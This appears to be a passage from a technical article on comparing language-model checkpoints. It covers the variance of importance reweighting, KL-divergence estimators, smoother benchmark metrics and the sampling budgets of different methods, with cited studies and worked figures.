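| Training step | Identical answers | Implied Var(w) | Variance relative to independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 0.23 | about a ninth |
| 50 | 32% | 51 | 26 times |
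| 250 | 12% | 16,000 | 8,000 times |

The last column assumes that the weights are unrelated to the scores. Differences between prompts would probably make all three figures worse. Even so, reweighting looks competitive with coupling at step 10 but useless by step 50.

The observed variance can be small even when this failure occurs. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that the method needs roughly exp(KL(B ‖ A)) outputs when log w stays close to its average under B. A much smaller sample usually misses the rare outputs with enormous weights, so the average weight falls well below 1 and the observed variance is misleadingly low. *Stable Asynchrony* describes a common check, the effective sample size (Σw)² / Σw², but missing those outputs can also make this figure misleadingly high.

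Researchers who train language models by reinforcement learning face the same problem when they reuse old outputs. *VESPO* (2026) calls plain sequence weighting impractical because its variance grows exponentially with length. Common remedies use the ratio for one token at a time or average the log-ratios over the length of the text. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that both are biased, which may be tolerable in training but would give a wrong estimate of D. If the first m tokens determine the score, as they may for refusals, the evaluator can multiply the ratios for those tokens only. The estimate is still unbiased, and the rest of the text adds no variance.

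Reweighting also requires that A can produce every text that B can, so truncated samplers can bias it. Inexact probabilities bias it too. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that generation and training software running identical weights usually assigned similar probabilities to a token, but in extreme cases the two probabilities differed by as much as 1.0.

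### Measuring distance instead of behaviour

A developer may only want to know how much fine-tuning changed the model. They can measure this without any scores, using a distance between the checkpoints' distributions. The simplest estimate of KL(A ‖ B) averages log(A(y) / B(y)) over outputs from A, but it is noisy and can be negative even though the true KL never is.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, replace the log-ratio of each sampled token with its exact average over the vocabulary:

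KL estimate for one output = Σₖ Σᵢ A(i | y₁ … yₖ₋₁) × log( A(i | y₁ … yₖ₋₁) / B(i | y₁ … yₖ₋₁) )

Each position now contributes the exact KL between the two next-token distributions, so the estimate is never negative. Amini and colleagues prove that it is unbiased and that its variance is never higher than that of the simple estimate. It requires the same order of computation, because the network already produces the full distribution at every position.

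For 1,000 tosses of the coins, the true KL is 0.2. The simple estimate from one sequence has a standard deviation of 0.63 and is negative about 38% of the time, whereas the improved estimate is exactly 0.2 for every sequence. On real text, the improved estimate still has some noise because the distances depend on which text is sampled from A.

Amini and colleagues tested the estimators on GPT-2 before and after training it to write positive film reviews. With one output for each of 512 prompts, the simple and improved estimates both averaged a KL of 6.76, with standard deviations of 0.16 and 0.11. The improved estimate therefore needs about half as many outputs for the same precision. A popular alternative adds w − 1 to the log-ratio to keep it positive. This alternative averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54, because a few outputs had extremely large weights and the computation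 was numerically unstable.

The same passes through the networks give the TV at every position, which helps to predict how long linked outputs will stay together.

The distance between two models can be large even if behaviour has not changed. Suppose A always writes "do not" and B writes "don't" half the time. Ten such places in an answer give a KL of 6.9, more than the whole effect of the film-review training. The distance can also be small when the change is serious. If B gives a dangerous answer in one run out of 1,000 and A never does, KL(A ‖ B) can be as low as 0.001. Distances are most useful for ruling out large changes, because the two models' rates of any yes-or-no outcome cannot differ by more than the TV between their complete outputs.

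Some evaluators keep a benchmark but replace its accuracy score with a smoother one. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann et al., 2025) found that small experiments predicted the performance of larger models more reliably when they used measures such as perplexity, which reflects how much probability a model gives to a fixed text. Computing these probabilities involves no sampling noise, but a model's probability for a reference answer may not track how often it would write a correct one.

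Heineman and colleagues also recommend averaging scores over neighbouring checkpoints. Accuracy on a science benchmark varied by up to 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 checkpoints of one-billion-parameter models. Averaging reduces this variation, but the averaged score measures several checkpoints rather than the one a developer may want to release.

### A budget for one comparison

Suppose a developer compares two checkpoints on 500 prompts, and each checkpoint succeeds about half the time on every prompt. For sampling noise to contribute a standard error of at most one percentage point, the total number of pairs of runs must be at least 10,000 times the variance of a single pair's difference.

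For an answer that is one of two letters, with success rates of 50% and 52%, the costs are:

| Method | Requests to the models | Standard error from sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilities | 1,000 | 0 |
| Independent runs | 10,000 | 1 point |
| Shared noise | 1,000 | 0.6 points |

Reweighting needs the same probabilities that already give the exact answer, so there is no reason to use it here. Shared noise is useful only if the server accepts seeds but does not return probabilities.

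For a 2,000-token output, assume that the last token settles the score and that pairs which have split by then have independent scores. The table shows how many complete outputs the developer has to generate, with at least one run per prompt:

| Method | TV of 0.001 per token | TV of 0.01 | TV of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Shared Gumbel noise | 8,600 to 9,800 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
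| Whole-output coupling | 1,000 | 3,500 | 9,800 |
| Reweighting A's outputs | 500 | 3,100 | impractical |

Exact probabilities are unavailable at this length. Estimating KL or TV would take only a few hundred outputs but would not give the difference in success rates. The last two rows model the text as a series of biased coin flips, which is close to the best case for reweighting, so real checkpoints would probably need more outputs. Both methods also require running the checkpoints on finished texts, and the table does not include that computation.

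Reweighting does best when the checkpoints are very close, because for small differences its variance is proportional to the square of the difference, while the variance under whole-output coupling is proportional to the difference itself. If the score settled at token 20 instead of token 2,000, shared noise would leave 18% to 33% of the sampling variance at a total variation distance of 0.01, and 1,800 to 3,300 outputs would be enough.

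These budgets do not include prompt noise. If the true difference varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 10 points, prompt noise adds a standard error of 0.45 points with 500 prompts and 1.4 points with 50, whichever method the developer uses. With only 50 prompts, the error bar is also less reliable. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual formulas, which rely on averages being approximately normal, do not represent uncertainty adequately on small, specialised benchmarks.
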